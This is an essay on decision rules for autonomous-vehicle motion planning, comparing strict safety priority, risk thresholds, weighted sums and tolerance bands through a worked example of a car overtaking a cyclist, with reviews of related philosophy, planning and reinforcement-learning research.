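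A weaker form of the objection still holds. Strict priority for safety always leaves the car an option, but it selects the safest one, which may be not to travel. No benefit of the journey can change that choice unless the benefit is itself a reduction in harm.

### Trips already begun, and the harm of not driving

One reply is that the passenger has already decided to travel, so the motion planner only has to find the safest way of continuing. This describes the planner's job correctly, but what roboticists call the freezing robot problem can arise during a trip as well as before it. Suppose the car behind the cyclist could also pull over, wait until the road was empty and then drive on, with an expected harm of 0.95 and a delay of 300 seconds. Strict priority would then select pulling over instead of A, and might do so again at the next cyclist.

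The reply also makes the passenger and the planner follow different principles. Suppose that driving instead of taking the bus saves the passenger 30 minutes and adds five serious injuries per million trips. Choosing the car then saves 360 seconds for each unit of added harm. Overtaking with plenty of room saves 1,400 seconds per unit, nearly four times as much. It would be strange to allow the first trade but forbid the second however much time it saved. A defender could say that the planner acts as the passenger's agent and owes the cyclist more care than the passenger does, but that claim would need its own argument.

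Another reply is to count the harm of the alternatives. People who don't take an automated car may walk, cycle or drive themselves, and some of them would be in more danger, or cause more, than in the automated car. An ambulance that stayed in its garage would be the clearest case of caution doing harm. The German Ethics Commission's positive balance of risks applies this kind of comparison to the technology as a whole, where it works well. For a single trip, the comparison can favour either the automated car or the alternative. If the train is safer than the car, strict priority for safety selects the train, even if it takes three hours longer.

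Counting all the harm can also change the choice among trajectories. While the car follows the cyclist, drivers stuck behind it may lose patience and overtake dangerously. If this risk adds 0.001 units of harm per second of delay, A's total rises to 1.040 and B's to 1.032, so B is now the safer option and a lexicographic planner passes. That seems the right result, but it depends on an estimate far smaller than the planner's likely error. The planner still gives no weight to the passenger's time, because it counts delay only as a cause of injury.

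### Priority above a threshold

The remaining reply is to keep strict priority for serious risks but let the planner treat very small ones, which philosophers call *de minimis*, as zero. Under this threshold rule, the priority on safety settles some decisions but not all of them. Most people seem to reason this way when they get into a car.

Lee-Stronach defends a version in which the threshold depends on the situation. An official who pursued every far-fetched possibility would decide slowly and badly, so the right threshold is the one that produces the best expected results for safety when officials follow it as a rule, with passenger satisfaction as the tie-breaker. The rule uses odds instead of bare probabilities. It drops any possibility that is sufficiently less probable than the most probable alternative, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

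In the illustration, raising the speed limit makes pedestrians more alert, so the chance that they are careless is 0.1%, with a loss of 1,000 units if they are. Under the present limit, the chance is 45% and the loss is 2 units. The expected loss is 1.0 under the higher limit and 0.9 under the present one, so giving safety strict priority means keeping the present limit. Applying a threshold of 1 to 99 removes the 0.1% possibility, which reduces the expected loss from the higher limit to zero. Because this leaves out how bad the unlikely outcome would be, the official raises the limit, even though that option is worse for safety on the original estimates.

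The same threshold would be dangerous in driving. Even the close pass causes only three serious injuries per million encounters, so with a threshold of 1 to 99 the planner would ignore the risks of all four trajectories. They would tie on safety, and the car would choose the quickest, D. A much lower threshold avoids this, but Lee-Stronach's criterion then gives little reason to ignore any risk the planner has already calculated. If the best threshold is the one that does most for safety, with passengers' time as a tie-breaker, a threshold that leads the car to choose A is better than one that leads it to choose B. Ignoring small risks helps an official with limited time to think, but it helps the planner only if leaving them out makes it faster and therefore safer.

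### When permitted risks add up

A further problem affects any threshold, wherever it lies. Suppose the threshold is 2 serious injuries per million. A pass with less room (C), at 1.60, falls below it, so the planner may weigh the saved time against the risk and choose to pass. The same is true at the next cyclist. But the two passes together carry a risk of 3.20, which is above the threshold and higher than the risk of the close pass that the rule forbids outright. If n acts each have an independent probability p of causing an injury, the probability that at least one of them does so is

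1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a million passes like C, treating 1.60 in a million as the chance of an injury each time, this comes to about 80%.

Smith and Jackson used an argument of this kind against thresholds. Huemer states the principle that thresholds violate: if it is right to do one act whether or not one does a second, and right to do the second whether or not one does the first, then it is right to do both. The principle does not cover cases where the rightness of one act depends on whether the other is done. If cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, cutting one is right only if the other is intact. Overtaking two cyclists on different roads involves no such dependence.

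Huemer's main illustration is criminal justice. If knowingly punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, a court may still convict as long as the chance of innocence is below the threshold. But even if courts are a thousand times stricter than that, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so the risk from the policy as a whole exceeds the threshold even though the risk from each verdict is far below it. A manufacturer with a large fleet faces the same problem because it approves a policy for millions of encounters and can predict that some will end in injury.

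A defender might apply the threshold to a whole sequence of acts, so that each pass would use up part of an allowance. After passing one cyclist at 1.60, the car would have 0.40 left. Following the next cyclist would take 1.00, so the car would have no permitted trajectory. If the allowance covered the whole fleet, the first few cars on the road each morning would exhaust it. Huemer finds the same oddity in the courts, where one jury might need a 95% probability of guilt and another 99%, depending on whom its members had convicted before.

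A better defence applies the threshold to each person separately. On this view, nobody may expose a particular individual to a risk above t, but it can be permissible to create a large overall risk that someone will be harmed. This suits traffic, where a car usually passes different people and each cyclist can complain only about the danger to themselves. It also explains why D is objectionable even when a fleet's average risk is low.

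However, a cyclist who commutes along a busy road may be put at risk thousands of times. At 4,000 passes a year like C, the yearly chance of a serious injury would be about 0.6%, even if every driver stayed within the limit. Huemer also shows that a limit on the risk to each person can forbid a small risk and permit a massacre. If the limit is 10%, a soldier may not end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but may end it by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million inhabitants, because no inhabitant's risk is above 10%. In driving, a limit of 2 in a million per person would forbid a single pass with a risk of 3 in a million, but permit a software update that exposed 50 million cyclists to a risk of 1.9 in a million each and would be expected to injure 95 of them.

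Lee-Stronach replies that the contradiction often comes from describing the decision in two ways. An official can ask whether pedestrians are in danger on weekdays and, separately, whether they are in danger at weekends. Each possibility may be improbable enough to ignore, while the possibility of danger at some time in the week is not. The official has to settle which description matters. If children are mostly out at weekends, fairness may require looking at their risk separately. If a danger threatens everyone equally, as a nuclear accident might, the total risk matters. Once that is settled, the odds-based threshold leaves a consistent set of possibilities. This is a good answer for a single decision, but *Morality Under Risk* treats decisions spread over time as a separate problem, and overtaking one cyclist after another involves a series of such decisions.

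Even for a single pass, whether a risk falls below the threshold can depend on how the outcomes are described. Smith imagines ten million pills, one of which is poisoned while the others cure headaches. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, handing a friend a pill at random is permissible. If ten pills are poisoned, the chance of handing over a poisoned one rises to 1 in a million, which is too high. But someone could list the ten poisoned pills as separate outcomes, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and ignore them all. A planner could do the same with the close pass. If half its risk of 3.00 came from the cyclist swerving and half from oncoming traffic, each half would be below 2.00 and D would count as safe.

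Smith's solution is to set the threshold by abnormality instead of probability. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a well-maintained car would need one, such as a sudden loss of consciousness or failed brakes. Splitting an outcome into parts doesn't evade this threshold, because an outcome that can happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the most normal of those ways.

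This matches ordinary judgement about overtaking quite well. If a car hits a cyclist after leaving two metres of room, people want to know how it happened, whereas in a close pass the cyclist's wobble is enough to explain the collision. But planners calculate probabilities, and somebody would have to decide which accidents call for explanation and how strongly. The approach is also very strict about pure chance. On Smith's account, even one poisoned pill in ten million is too risky, because nothing special has to happen for the friend to get it. A sensor that failed at random once in ten million encounters would seem to pose the same kind of risk on every trajectory.

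### Whether ordinary practice puts a price on risk

Huemer avoids the problem by giving up strict priority. If the certainty of injury is a reason of weight W against an act, a probability p of injury is a reason of weight p × W. Two passes then count exactly twice as much as one, and no threshold is needed. Because W can be very large, safety can still outweigh convenience in all but extreme cases.

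Everyday behaviour seems to support the view that any risk can be weighed against other benefits, since even people who deny this accept some risk when they travel. Smith points out that many people would drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache, although they know that the drive could kill someone. Governments set speed limits far above walking pace and put money values on preventing injuries when they plan roads.

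The practice shows that hardly anyone lives by the third premise, but it is much weaker evidence of what a car may do to a cyclist, because it doesn't show that the people at risk have agreed. A driver who speeds to save a minute reveals something about how they value their own time against their own safety and the chance of a fine, but nothing about what risk the cyclist they pass would accept. Money values for safety have a similar limitation, since they rest largely on what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, and in the example the passenger saves time at the cyclist's risk.

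A cyclist who rides on a public road probably consents to some risk from traffic, but many cyclists have no other practical route, and accepting lawful, careful overtaking doesn't mean accepting a close pass. Political consent covers more, because cyclists vote and elected governments approve the rules under which cars overtake them. But voters approve whole systems of traffic law, seldom a specific trade-off between injury and delay, and children can't vote.

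A fairer argument relies on many people taking both roles. Over many encounters, someone who is the passenger half the time and the cyclist the other half would gain the same 44 years per additional serious injury from B compared with A, which most people would presumably accept. D would gain them only about 220 days per additional injury, which many would refuse. The argument doesn't cover people who cycle because they can't afford a car, since they would bear the extra risk and get none of the time. Lee-Stronach reports that for the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whether a risk is acceptable depends on whether it belongs to a social system that persistently seeks justice. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson never explains what belonging to such a system involves, but the idea does describe what is missing when the same people always bear the risk.

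A cyclist might well agree to B even without sharing in the benefits of driving, because the added risk is tiny and having a car behind them for 40 seconds is unpleasant. But this agreement covers one manoeuvre under particular conditions and doesn't set a general rate for trading risk against delay. A weighted sum can switch to the close pass when oncoming traffic is heavy, and a cyclist who agreed to be passed with plenty of room hasn't agreed to that.

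## How a tolerance band combines the two rules

A tolerance band allows a car to pass a cyclist with plenty of room but rules out a close pass, however much time it would save.

### The rule and its results

The planner works in two steps:

1. Find the lowest expected harm of any feasible trajectory. Call it H*.
2. Among the trajectories with h(x) ≤ H* + δ, choose the one with the least delay. If several tie on delay, choose the safest of them.

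A tolerance band works like sequential solving, except that the second step also allows trajectories slightly more dangerous than the safest one. The band's width δ is an amount of harm, so it has the same unit as h.

Staying behind the cyclist (A) is the safest option, so H* is 1.00. With a width of 0.05, the band extends to 1.05 and contains A and B. The car chooses B because it is quicker. Other widths give other results:

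| Band width δ | Trajectories in the band | Choice | Weights that give the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | Above 1,400 |
| 0.05 | A, B | B | About 5.05 to 1,400 |
| 0.65 | A, B, C | C | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | D | Below about 5.05 |

The choice changes only when δ reaches 0.02, 0.60 or 2.00, the amounts by which the harms of B, C and D exceed A's.

A width of 0.65 selects C, which no weighted sum can do. Every trajectory on the Pareto front is selected by some width, even where the front is not convex. For any trajectory x on the front, if the width δ is h(x) − H*, every trajectory in the band is at least as safe as x. A quicker trajectory in the band would therefore dominate x, which is impossible because x is on the front. So x has the least delay in the band.

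The tie-break in step 2 ensures that the planner never picks a dominated trajectory. Suppose the car could also pass with a harm of 1.04 and a delay of 12 seconds. This pass and B would both be within the 0.05 band and have the same delay, so without the tie-break the planner might choose the more dangerous one without saving any time.

### What the band repairs

With a band of 0.05, the car no longer waits 28 seconds to avoid 0.02 units of harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with harms spread evenly between 1 and 3, the band would contain about 25 candidates, so delay would also matter in nearly every replanning cycle instead of once every three minutes.

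The band is less effective against errors in the harm estimates. With the same random errors as before (a standard deviation of 0.1), a band of 0.05 raises the chance of picking B over A only from 44% to 58%, because the error is often larger than the band.

In dense traffic, a long delay could also make a weighted sum switch from the wide pass (B) to the close one (D). A band of 0.05 prevents this, whether the wait is 12 seconds or an hour, because D's harm is 2.00 above the minimum. Like a lexicographic order, the band gives the same choice in any unit of delay, but the designer has to convert δ if the unit of harm changes.

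### A fixed price or a fixed quantity

In convex problems, every band has an implied weight. The smooth example from the discussion of large weights shows how to find it. The car could adjust its trajectory by an amount x between 0 and 1, with a harm of 1 + x² and a delay of 40 − 10x. The lowest harm is 1, so a band of width δ requires x² ≤ δ. Delay falls as x rises, so the car goes to the edge of the band:

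x = √δ, with a delay of 40 − 10√δ

Widening the band a little reduces delay at a rate of 5/√δ seconds per unit of harm. This rate is both the multiplier of the harm constraint and the implied weight. For δ = 0.04, x is 0.2 and the multiplier is 25. A weighted sum with w = 25 has its minimum at the same point, x = 5/w = 0.2. As δ shrinks towards zero, the multiplier grows without limit, which fits the earlier result that no finite weight reproduces the lexicographic order on this curve.

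The general argument uses the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective at a price λ:

d(x) + λ·(h(x) − H* − δ)

H* and δ are fixed numbers, so minimising this expression over x is the same as minimising λ·h(x) + d(x), a weighted sum with w = λ. If the problem is convex and δ is above zero, there is a λ for which the band's solution minimises this sum.

However, the implied weight changes with the scene. Suppose heavier traffic means the same adjustment saves twice as much time, so the delay is 40 − 20x. The band still limits the car to x = 0.2, with 0.04 units of extra harm, but the implied weight doubles to 50. With a weighted sum that stays at w = 25, the car moves to x = 0.4 and accepts 0.16 units of extra harm, four times as much. The band limits the extra harm by letting the implied weight vary, whereas a weighted sum with a fixed weight lets the extra harm vary. Economists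 draw the same distinction between a pollution cap, which limits the amount of pollution, and a pollution tax, which sets its price.

A weighted sum trades harm against time at a fixed rate, which is more efficient across a fleet. If encounters are split evenly between the two kinds of traffic, cars with the 0.04 band save an average of 3 seconds. A weighted sum with w at about 39.5 causes the same average harm but saves 3.16 seconds, because the cars accept more harm where it saves more time. Under the weighted sum, cyclists in heavier traffic each bear 0.064 units of extra harm, compared with 0.016 for the others. Someone who thinks a cyclist's protection shouldn't depend on how busy the road is might reasonably prefer the band, even though it saves 0.16 seconds less on average.

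When the options are a list of separate trajectories, a tolerance band may lead to the same choice as any weight in a range, or to a choice that no weight would give. In the cyclist example, the 0.05 band gives the same choice as any weight between about 5.05 and 1,400, so a regulator who knew only the band's width could not work out which weight the designer had in mind.

### A weighted sum inside the band

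One weakness of the plain band is that the planner will accept any added harm within the allowance to save any amount of time. With a width of 0.65, it chooses C over B, adding 0.58 units of harm to save 2 seconds, and it would do the same to save a tenth of a second.

A designer can prevent this by using a weighted sum, instead of delay alone, to choose among the trajectories in the band. With w = 4 and δ = 0.65, the scores are:

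| Trajectory | Score, 4h + d | In the band? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44.00 | Yes |
| B | 16.08 | Yes |
| C | 16.40 | Yes |
| D | 14.00 | No |

The weighted sum alone would pick D and the band alone would pick C, but together they pick B. The band excludes D, and C saves less than 2.32 seconds compared with B, the minimum needed to justify its extra harm under the weight.

The combined rule includes the simpler ones as special cases. Setting δ to zero gives the lexicographic order, setting w to zero gives the plain band, and making the band wide enough to include every trajectory gives an ordinary weighted sum. With δ at 0.65, the car chooses C for weights below about 3.45, B from there to 1,400, and A above that. A badly chosen weight can therefore still make the car slower or less safe than necessary, but it can't raise the harm above 1.65.

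The designer now has to justify two numbers instead of one. The first sets how much extra danger the car may ever impose to save time, and the second sets how much time makes a smaller danger worthwhile. The Munich planner also combines a limit with a weighted sum, but its maximum acceptable risk is a fixed level that doesn't depend on the safest trajectory available.

### Relative widths and fixed levels

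The difference between a band and a fixed level matters when the whole road becomes safer or more dangerous. Suppose all four harms in the cyclist example fall to a tenth of their original values on a wide, quiet road and rise to five times those values on a narrow, busy one. The delays stay the same. The table compares an absolute width, a relative width and a fixed level, all of which give B on the original road:

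| Limit on harm | Quiet road | Original road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 above the minimum | B | B | A |
| At most 5% above the minimum | B | B | B |
| At most 1.05 | D | B | No trajectory qualifies |

The fixed level permits the close pass on the quiet road, even though a wide pass would be almost three times as safe. On the busy road, no option meets the fixed level, so the designer has to add another rule for that case, such as taking the safest option. Unlike a band, though, a fixed level limits the total danger of any pass it permits. With a band, the car can choose a very dangerous trajectory if every other trajectory is at least as dangerous.

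Skalse, Hammond and colleagues point out in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a fixed level can be hard to set, because a designer may want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing in advance how safe it can be. The designer doesn't need to know this if the tolerance is measured from the best available option.

A relative width is easy to state in words. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who is willing to arrive "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". Skalse and colleagues suggest a relative width as an option because it also works when the designer doesn't know the scale of the numbers.

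A percentage is harder to defend for harm. On the busy road, the 5% band permits up to 0.25 units of extra harm, five times as much as on the original road, because the cyclist is already in more danger. The best argument for this is probably that errors in the estimates also grow with the danger. A percentage doesn't work for rules that the car can fully obey, because the smallest possible violation is zero and 5% of zero is zero.

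### Rounding harm into intervals

Rounding can also make nearly equal values count as ties. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) apply it to a ranked list of driving rules in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about behaviour over time, such as "always stay in the lane", with measures of how badly a trajectory breaks each rule.

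In one example, two trajectories have violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2) on two ranked rules. A strict lexicographic order prefers the first trajectory because its violation of the higher-ranked rule is 0.001 smaller, even though its violation of the second rule is fifty times larger.

To avoid this, the researchers divide the possible violations of each rule into intervals and compare only the interval numbers. Full compliance has its own interval, numbered 0. Small violations fall into interval 1, larger ones into interval 2, and so on, with no upper limit on the last interval. The intervals need not have equal widths. For instance, speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h could fall into the same interval, while speeding by 10 km/h falls into a worse one. If 3.005 and 3.006 share an interval, the trajectories are ranked by the second rule, which favors the second trajectory.

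Rounding uses fixed intervals, whereas a tolerance band starts at the harm of the safest trajectory. Suppose the harms in the cyclist example fall into intervals 0.05 wide, with boundaries at 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05. A's harm of 1.00 is at the top of one interval and B's harm of 1.02 is in the next, so the car stays behind the cyclist. If the designer keeps the same width but moves every boundary up by 0.03, A and B share an interval and the car passes.

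In return, a trajectory's interval numbers don't depend on which other trajectories are available. The planner can therefore combine these numbers into a single score that reproduces the lexicographic order of the rounded values. Debreu's theorem doesn't prevent this because each rule has only a finite number of intervals.

Halder and colleagues build the score by giving each rule its own group of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. They illustrate the method with a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and keep to the lane, in that order. Collisions have two possible values and need one digit, progress has seven and needs three, and lane keeping has four and needs two. The score is

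32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

A trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane has interval numbers (0, 1, 1) and a score of 5. One that stays in its lane but makes little progress has (0, 5, 0) and a score of 20, and one that collides has (1, 4, 0) and a score of 48. The lower rules can add at most 27 points, so they can never outweigh a collision. The score is a weighted sum with large weights, but it matches the lexicographic ordering of the interval numbers exactly because the violations are rounded.

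The researchers tested how far rounding moves the solution from the strict lexicographic one. Their test problem used a single number that starts at zero and can change by up to 1.35 at each of eight steps. Eight ranked rules require it to be above or below a given threshold at each step. In one scenario with five intervals per rule, the rounded solution violated the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third, something the strict solution could not do. Averaged over the rules on which the rounded solution could do worse, violations were up to 0.9 higher per rule than the strict order required.

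They then varied the total number of intervals from 8 to 160 in 10,000 scenarios with random thresholds. The average error fell significantly as the intervals became finer, no matter how the researchers divided them among the rules. This shows that rounding can come close to strict priority, but not whether that is desirable. One purpose of the rounding was to permit an extra violation when it brings a large improvement on a lower rule, yet the measure counts every extra violation as an error.

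For driving, the team used 12 rules in simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. The complete score takes up 52 bits, so it fits in a standard 64-bit integer. In one scenario, the car was waiting to turn left at a busy intersection when an ambulance approached from behind. The car moved aside to let it through, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in.

Across 1,750 scenarios, planning with the single score took an average of 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for sequential solving. Sequential solving found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, and in the rest the two methods gave nearly identical results. The failures are partly due to the solver, which generates random trajectories and discards those that break a constraint. It can easily run out of trajectories when each stage adds another constraint. Even 0.38 seconds is nearly four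 times as long as a typical replanning cycle, and the team has not yet tested the planner on a real road.

Setting the intervals also involves ethical choices. In the driving tests, the collision rule had only two values, so a gentle bump and a fatal crash counted as equally bad. In an unavoidable collision, the lower rules would then determine how the car behaved. Censi and colleagues had avoided this problem by measuring the severity of the impact. Halder and colleagues note that other divisions are possible, but they still had to set the range of each remaining rule by hand.

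### Bands in agents that learn to drive

Researchers in planning and machine learning used tolerance bands well before Halder's planner. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) added them to lexicographic Markov decision processes under the name "slack". They tested the method on a semi-autonomous car whose driver wants a short journey but also little manual driving. Strict priority for travel time would make the driver take the wheel even to save a second. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, a companion paper by Wray and Zilberstein, extended slack to situations that the planner can observe only partly. Neither paper's example traded safety against time.

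In a sequence of decisions, a tolerance can apply to each action or to the whole plan, and the two are very different. Suppose each action may be worse than the best one by up to τ, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The total loss on the primary objective can then be as large as

τ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 per action permits a total loss of 5. To limit the total to 0.05, the tolerance per action must be 0.0005. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* says that the slacks for which Wray and colleagues proved their guarantees are generally too tight to express what users want, and this calculation helps to explain why. Larger slacks can work in practice, but without the guarantee.

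Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a tolerance band to city driving. They started from thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a 1998 method in which an agent learns how good each action is for each objective and treats all actions above a fixed level as good enough. Because the values a neural network learns can be very inaccurate, Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed level with a tolerance measured from the best action's value. If the network overestimates every action by the same amount, the error cancels out.

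Their agent drove in a simulator through the intersection of a major and a minor road. Its objectives, in order, were to avoid impossible lane changes, avoid collisions, follow the rules on yielding and turning, and drive quickly and comfortably. The researchers compared it with an agent that learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards. They trained the agents for up to 30 hours and then tested them in 1,000 random episodes:

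| Agent | Collisions | Yielding violations | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Tolerance band | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Tolerance band, with risk learned separately for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Trying other weights did not clearly improve the weighted-sum agent. Besides using the band, though, the lexicographic agents learned safety and traffic rules as separate, simpler tasks and used hand-written rules for lane changes and comfort. The tolerance was wide during training, at 0.2 on a scale where one collision carries a penalty of 1, and the researchers adjusted it by hand before testing. Even the best collision rate, about one episode in 28, would be unacceptable on a real road. The comparison shows that dividing up the task this way helped the agent learn, but not how much of the improvement came from the band.

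Skalse and colleagues developed the approach into two general families of learning algorithms. One family selects actions with a tolerance, as Li and Czarnecki's agent does. The other improves the whole driving policy in small steps, while constraints keep the higher objectives within a tolerance of their best values. This tolerance leaves some room inside the constraints so that the Lagrangian method works. At each step, the algorithm in effect follows a weighted sum, but the multipliers adjust the weights throughout training. The tolerance shrinks to zero as training continues, so these agents are ultimately meant to follow strict priority.

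Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms in several simulated environments, including a driving task in dense traffic. The agent's first objective was to avoid collisions, each of which carried a penalty of 1, and its second was to reach its destination, which earned a reward of 10. All the algorithms, including the rival methods, collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second objective when the first is too difficult. For a car, this is a poor result from a method that puts safety first, though it may be reasonable in a game.

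A single reward can also express tolerance bands. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) use the term "action indifference space" for the set of actions close enough to the best one for a higher objective. Their method gives every action outside this set a value of minus infinity and ranks the rest by the lowest objective. It works with continuous actions such as steering angles, whereas Li and Czarnecki's agent chose from a list of nine actions. Rietz and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots.

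*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) makes the ranking of objectives depend on context, so an agent can switch orders as it moves between situations. This solves a different problem from the tolerance band, because a car that ranks safety first in every context still needs a way to handle nearly equal risks.

### Whether human drivers use weights or thresholds

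Traffic psychologists have long suggested that drivers keep their risk at a level they find tolerable, which is closer to a threshold than to a weighted sum. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, compared the two ideas using drone recordings of real traffic. Their data covered 1,667 encounters at a signalised intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing, in each of which a driver could go or wait.

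The researchers scored each option for safety and progress, each between −1 and 1. For every encounter, they looked for a weighting of the two scores that would make the driver's actual choice the best one. They then looked for a safety threshold that would also make that choice the best, with progress deciding among the options above the threshold. The threshold is a fixed acceptable level, so the study did not test a band measured from the safest option.

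The researchers found a suitable weight in every encounter. Thresholds explained fewer choices, and the share depended on how the researchers assumed drivers reason about each other. When they assumed that each driver responds to what the other actually does, thresholds explained 68% of choices at the intersection, 96.9% at the roundabout and all of them at the crossing. When they assumed that drivers don't try to predict each other's specific actions, thresholds explained about 72% at the intersection, 57% at the roundabout and 64 to 67% at the crossing.

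The perfect result for weights is only limited evidence in their favor, because a model that can adjust its weight for every decision can explain nearly any choice between two options. Most of the estimated weights were near one extreme or the other, with almost all the weight on progress when a driver went and almost none when a driver waited. The estimated thresholds were more stable, differing significantly between speed groups in 42% of comparisons, compared with 72% for the weights.

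For a fairer test, Sarkar and colleagues checked whether each model could predict decisions that they had not used to estimate it. They trained a statistical model on 80% of the encounters to estimate weights and thresholds from the type of manoeuvre, the location and the driver's speed, then tested it on the rest. Both approaches predicted drivers' choices better than always giving safety and progress equal weight. Weights were more accurate at the intersection and the roundabout, and thresholds at the crossing. The researchers suggest that thresholds fit better where drivers are more cautious, as they are around pedestrians.

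Their threshold formula may also understate how well strict thresholds would perform. It uses an option's safety score if that score is below the threshold and its progress score otherwise, then compares options on the same scale. With a threshold of 0, an unsafe option with a safety score of −0.1 beats a safe one with a progress score of −0.5. A driver who strictly put safety first up to that threshold would choose the safe option.

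## Where tolerance bands fail, and how wide they should be

A tolerance band treats two trajectories as equally safe if their harms are close enough. Such ties don't carry over from one pair to the next. X can tie with Y, and Y with Z, while X and Z are too far apart to tie. Three ways of passing a cyclist, with a band width of 0.05, show the trouble this causes:

| Trajectory | Expected harm | Delay |
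|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 12 |
| Y | 1.04 | 8 |
| Z | 1.08 | 4 |

### Cycles from comparing trajectories in pairs

Suppose the planner compares trajectories X, Y and Z two at a time. If the harms of two trajectories differ by more than 0.05, it ranks the safer one higher. Otherwise it ranks the quicker one higher. Y beats X because it adds only 0.04 units of harm and saves 4 seconds. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because Z's harm is 0.08 higher. Every trajectory loses to another, so there is no best one.

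*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) formalized the first half of this structure. Economists had assumed that indifference is transitive, which requires people to tell any two levels of utility apart. Luce dropped that assumption and described semiorders, in which one option ranks above another only if the difference is large enough to notice. A semiorder on harm alone ranks X above Z and leaves the other pairs tied, so the cycle appears only when delay breaks the ties.

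Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called the combined rule a lexicographic semiorder and showed that people sometimes follow it. He asked Harvard students to choose between pairs of gambles from a series of five, along which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. From 18 students, Tversky picked eight whose first answers suggested a cycle, and each of the eight then chose 20 times between every pair over five weeks. Six of them had cyclic preferences, and for five of those six the result was statistically significant. They tended to take the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better odds when the gambles were far apart. Because Tversky had selected the students, the experiment doesn't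 show how common such cycles are.

Tversky doubted that the rule was irrational. He saw it as an approximation that saves effort and usually works, provided that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". A driving planner breaks this condition itself by generating long lists of closely spaced trajectories. Suppose each trajectory in such a list is slightly quicker than the one before, but its harm is 0.04 higher. If the planner goes through the list in order and keeps the winner of each comparison, fifty comparisons take it from a harm of 1.00 to 3.00, the harm of the close pass (D). With X, Y and Z, whichever trajectory the planner checks last wins.

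Smoothing the edge of the band would not remove the problem. Tversky studied rules that take the difference between two options on each objective, convert it into an advantage or disadvantage with an increasing function, and add up the results. The band is a limiting case, in which differences in harm up to δ count for nothing. He proved that with two objectives, such a rule avoids cycles only if both functions have the same shape, apart from a change of unit. With three or more objectives, every function must be a straight line, which makes the rule a weighted sum, though the designer may first put each objective on a curved scale.

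### Measuring from the safest option

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, avoid the cycle by eliminating options instead of ranking pairs. Their procedure first discards every option that another option beats by more than the threshold on the most important criterion, then applies the next criterion to the survivors. When the first criterion is harm, a trajectory survives exactly when its harm is within δ of the lowest on the list, so this first step is equivalent to a band measured from the safest option. With X, Y and Z on the list, the harm limit is 1.05, so X and Y survive, and the planner chooses Y.

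If an oncoming car makes X impossible, Y becomes the safest option, the limit rises to 1.09, and the planner chooses Z. Losing X reverses its choice between Y and Z, even though it had not chosen X before. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), Manzini and Mariotti had already found that two-stage procedures of this kind can reverse a preference when the other available options change. These procedures still rule out some other inconsistencies. For instance, if the planner chooses Y from each of two lists of options, it also chooses Y from the two lists combined.

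Adding an option that nobody would want can have the same effect. With a width of 0.05, the car in the cyclist example waits for a gap and passes wide (B). If it could also pull over until the road is empty, with a harm of 0.95 and a delay of 300 seconds, the limit would fall to 1.00 and rule out B. The car would not pull over, but it would stay behind the cyclist (A) for another 28 seconds.

A designer can defend some of this. The band is meant to keep harm close to the lowest available, so the choice has to depend on what is available. But the choice also depends on how thoroughly the planner searched. If one processor finds X and Y and another finds Z, each must report the lowest harm it found as well as its preferred trajectory. Otherwise the planner compares only Y and Z and chooses Z. A manufacturer could also make its cars quicker by leaving the safest trajectories off the list. A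 regulator who sets a band width therefore needs to specify which options the planner must always consider, such as staying behind.

With fixed intervals, like those Halder and colleagues use for driving rules, the ranking of two trajectories doesn't depend on which others are available. If the boundaries are at 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, X and Y share an interval and Z falls into the next one, so the order is Y, X, Z, and Y still ranks above Z if X is unavailable. But a tiny difference in harm decides the ranking when two trajectories fall on either side of a boundary. A trajectory with a harm of 1.0499 ranks above one with 1.0501 even if it takes an hour longer, just as under strict priority.

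The band measured from the safest option always ends δ above the lowest harm, whereas an interval boundary can separate two trajectories that are almost equally safe. The harms of A and B differ by 0.02, so randomly placed boundaries 0.05 apart would separate them 40% of the time.

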